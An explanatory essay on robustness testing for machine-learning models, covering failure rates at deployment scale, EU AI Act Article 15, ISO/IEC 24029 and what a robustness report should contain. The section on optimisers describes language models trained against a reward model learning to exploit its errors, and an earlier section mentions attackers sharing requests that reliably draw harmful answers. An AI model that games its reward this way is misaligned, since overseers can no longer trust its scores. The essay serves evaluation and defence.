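The best argument for worst-case testing is that p, the share of inputs that are attacks, can change. Suppose attacks make up 0.01% of a bank's inputs and each costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error. By Raff and colleagues' calculation, a robust model that loses 2 points of accuracy isn't worth using. But if one criminal finds a reliable attack and others copy it, attacks may rise to 1% of inputs, and the same model becomes worthwhile. The bank couldn't predict this rise from a failure rate it measured before the discovery. Raff and colleagues expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as companies close easier routes.

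Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues in a subsection of his own that security depends on whether an error is easy to find, works repeatedly and also fools other models, even if such errors make up a negligible share of possible inputs. He considers it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a model trained to resist attacks outperformed an undefended one overall only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

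### Releasing a model to millions of users

A publicly released model receives both ordinary variation and attacks. Most users just word their requests differently, but if one in 10,000 tries to make the model fail, a million users include 100 attackers. Failures range from a useless answer to serious harm, so the developer needs a separate failure probability for each level of severity.

The expected number of failures is the failure probability multiplied by the number of uses. If the failure probability is 1 in 100,000, a million uses will produce ten failures on average, regardless of the mean distance to failure.

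| Failure probability | Expected failures in 1 million uses | In 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10 |

Ten failures in a million answers may be acceptable if those answers are merely useless, but probably not if they lead to serious injury. A larger mean distance doesn't guarantee fewer failures, as the two-model example showed.

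When rare failures matter most, a developer can use a targeted search to find and fix them, then a fresh random sample to estimate the remaining failure rate. The targeted search takes far less work than finding rare failures by random testing. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a tester who tries 10,000 random requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 random requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

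An overall failure probability also doesn't show which users the failures affect. Suppose 1% of requests are in one dialect, and the model fails on 1 in 1,000 of these but on no others. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but all ten failures expected in a million uses affect speakers of that dialect. To notice this, the developer would have to sample requests in that dialect separately and report their failure rate.

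The estimate also stops being valid if an attacker publishes a request that reliably produces harmful answers, because other users can copy it and quickly change the operational profile. Before release, the developer therefore also needs to know how much effort it would take a skilled attacker to find such a request, and how quickly the developer could block it.

### When an optimiser finds the errors

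Some worst-case inputs arise without an attacker. Developers often train a language model to give answers that get higher scores from a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. If the reward model gives some bad answers high scores, training can push the language model towards them.

Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target for optimisation. The reward model fits this description closely, because its scores may agree well with human judgement on ordinary answers and still be a poor guide to the answers that an optimiser selects.

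A simple form of optimisation shows the size of the effect. Suppose 1 in 100,000 answers is bad but scores higher than any good answer. A program that generates 16 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep a bad one about 0.016% of the time. If it generates 100,000, it will keep a bad one 63% of the time. The reward model's error rate on randomly chosen answers is the same in both cases. Training can have a similar effect with fewer answers, because each high score makes similar answers more likely.

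A failure probability estimated from ordinary answers is therefore too low here, and robust accuracy under small changes may be irrelevant, because training can change the answers a great deal. The developer needs to test the reward model on the answers that optimisation produces, for example by having people rate a sample at regular intervals during training. If the reward score keeps rising while the human ratings fall, the optimiser has begun to exploit the reward model's errors. The amount of training before that point is a kind of distance to failure, although it applies only to that reward model and training method.

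### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. It treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance.

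This division roughly matches the one between operational and adversarial robustness, but Article 15 concerns whole systems, so a vehicle with a fragile camera model could still be robust if a second sensor takes over when the camera fails. The optimiser case doesn't fit neatly into either part. The closest provision concerns systems that keep learning in use. Their providers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

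The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 55 covers general-purpose models separately. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

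*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 sets no metric or threshold. A provider therefore can't show compliance merely by reporting a mean distance of 0.5 or a robust accuracy of 60%. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, and the Commission is working with others on benchmarks and measurement methods.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from which Paul and colleagues took their broad definition of robustness, deals only with neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of assessment methods and lists performance measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the system detects). Part 2 covers formal methods, including proofs that an output won't change. Part 3 was still in development when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, and they expected it to add tests and metrics. They doubted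 that another general standard could be specific enough for every use, and proposed further standards for particular fields.

One suggestion is that a provider first state which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. A shop may accept many false alarms from a shoplifting detector that catches most thieves. A service that selects videos for children may reject many harmless videos to keep out a harmful one. A robustness score that counts every error equally would suit neither.

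### What a robustness report must state

A reader can use a robustness score only if the report also gives the choices behind it. The table lists what a usable report contains, with invented entries for a road-sign classifier that must handle images from a tilted camera.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and model version | Whether to install version 3.2 in delivery vans |
| Seed inputs | 2,000 sign pictures drawn at random from van cameras in March |
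| Source and range of changes | Loose camera mounts, with tilts of up to 45 degrees either way and no attacker |
| Measure of distance | Degrees of tilt |
| Failure test | Wrong label, with missed Stop signs also counted separately |
| Search | Every whole degree in order, with no failure found for 5% of signs |
| Accuracy without changes | 98.6% of single pictures |
| Distances to failure | Median 24 degrees, 10th percentile 9 degrees, full curve attached |
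| Failure probability in use | Below 2 in 10,000 sign encounters with 95% confidence, from 15,000 encounters without a miss |
| Tolerable rate | 2 in 10,000 encounters, with map data as a backup |
| Limits | No snow or night driving, and new tests after any software update |

From these entries, an engineer can see that a 10-degree slip in the mount would cause errors on at least a tenth of signs. The median of 24 degrees alone would have suggested a comfortable margin. If the report compares two models, it should also give a confidence interval for the difference, and if it compares two training methods, it should give the number of networks trained with each.

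If attacks are likely, the report must also describe the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues ask for the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, choice of starting input and permitted changes, and for a real system in which such an attacker would make sense. The number of attempts also matters, because if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

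The report should include results for both weaker and stronger attackers, because comparing them can expose a faulty search. An attacker with full knowledge of a model can do everything a less informed one can, so if the model appears more robust against the better-informed attacker, the search has missed failures. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion. They also count 18 published defences that later tests found to be less robust than their developers had reported.
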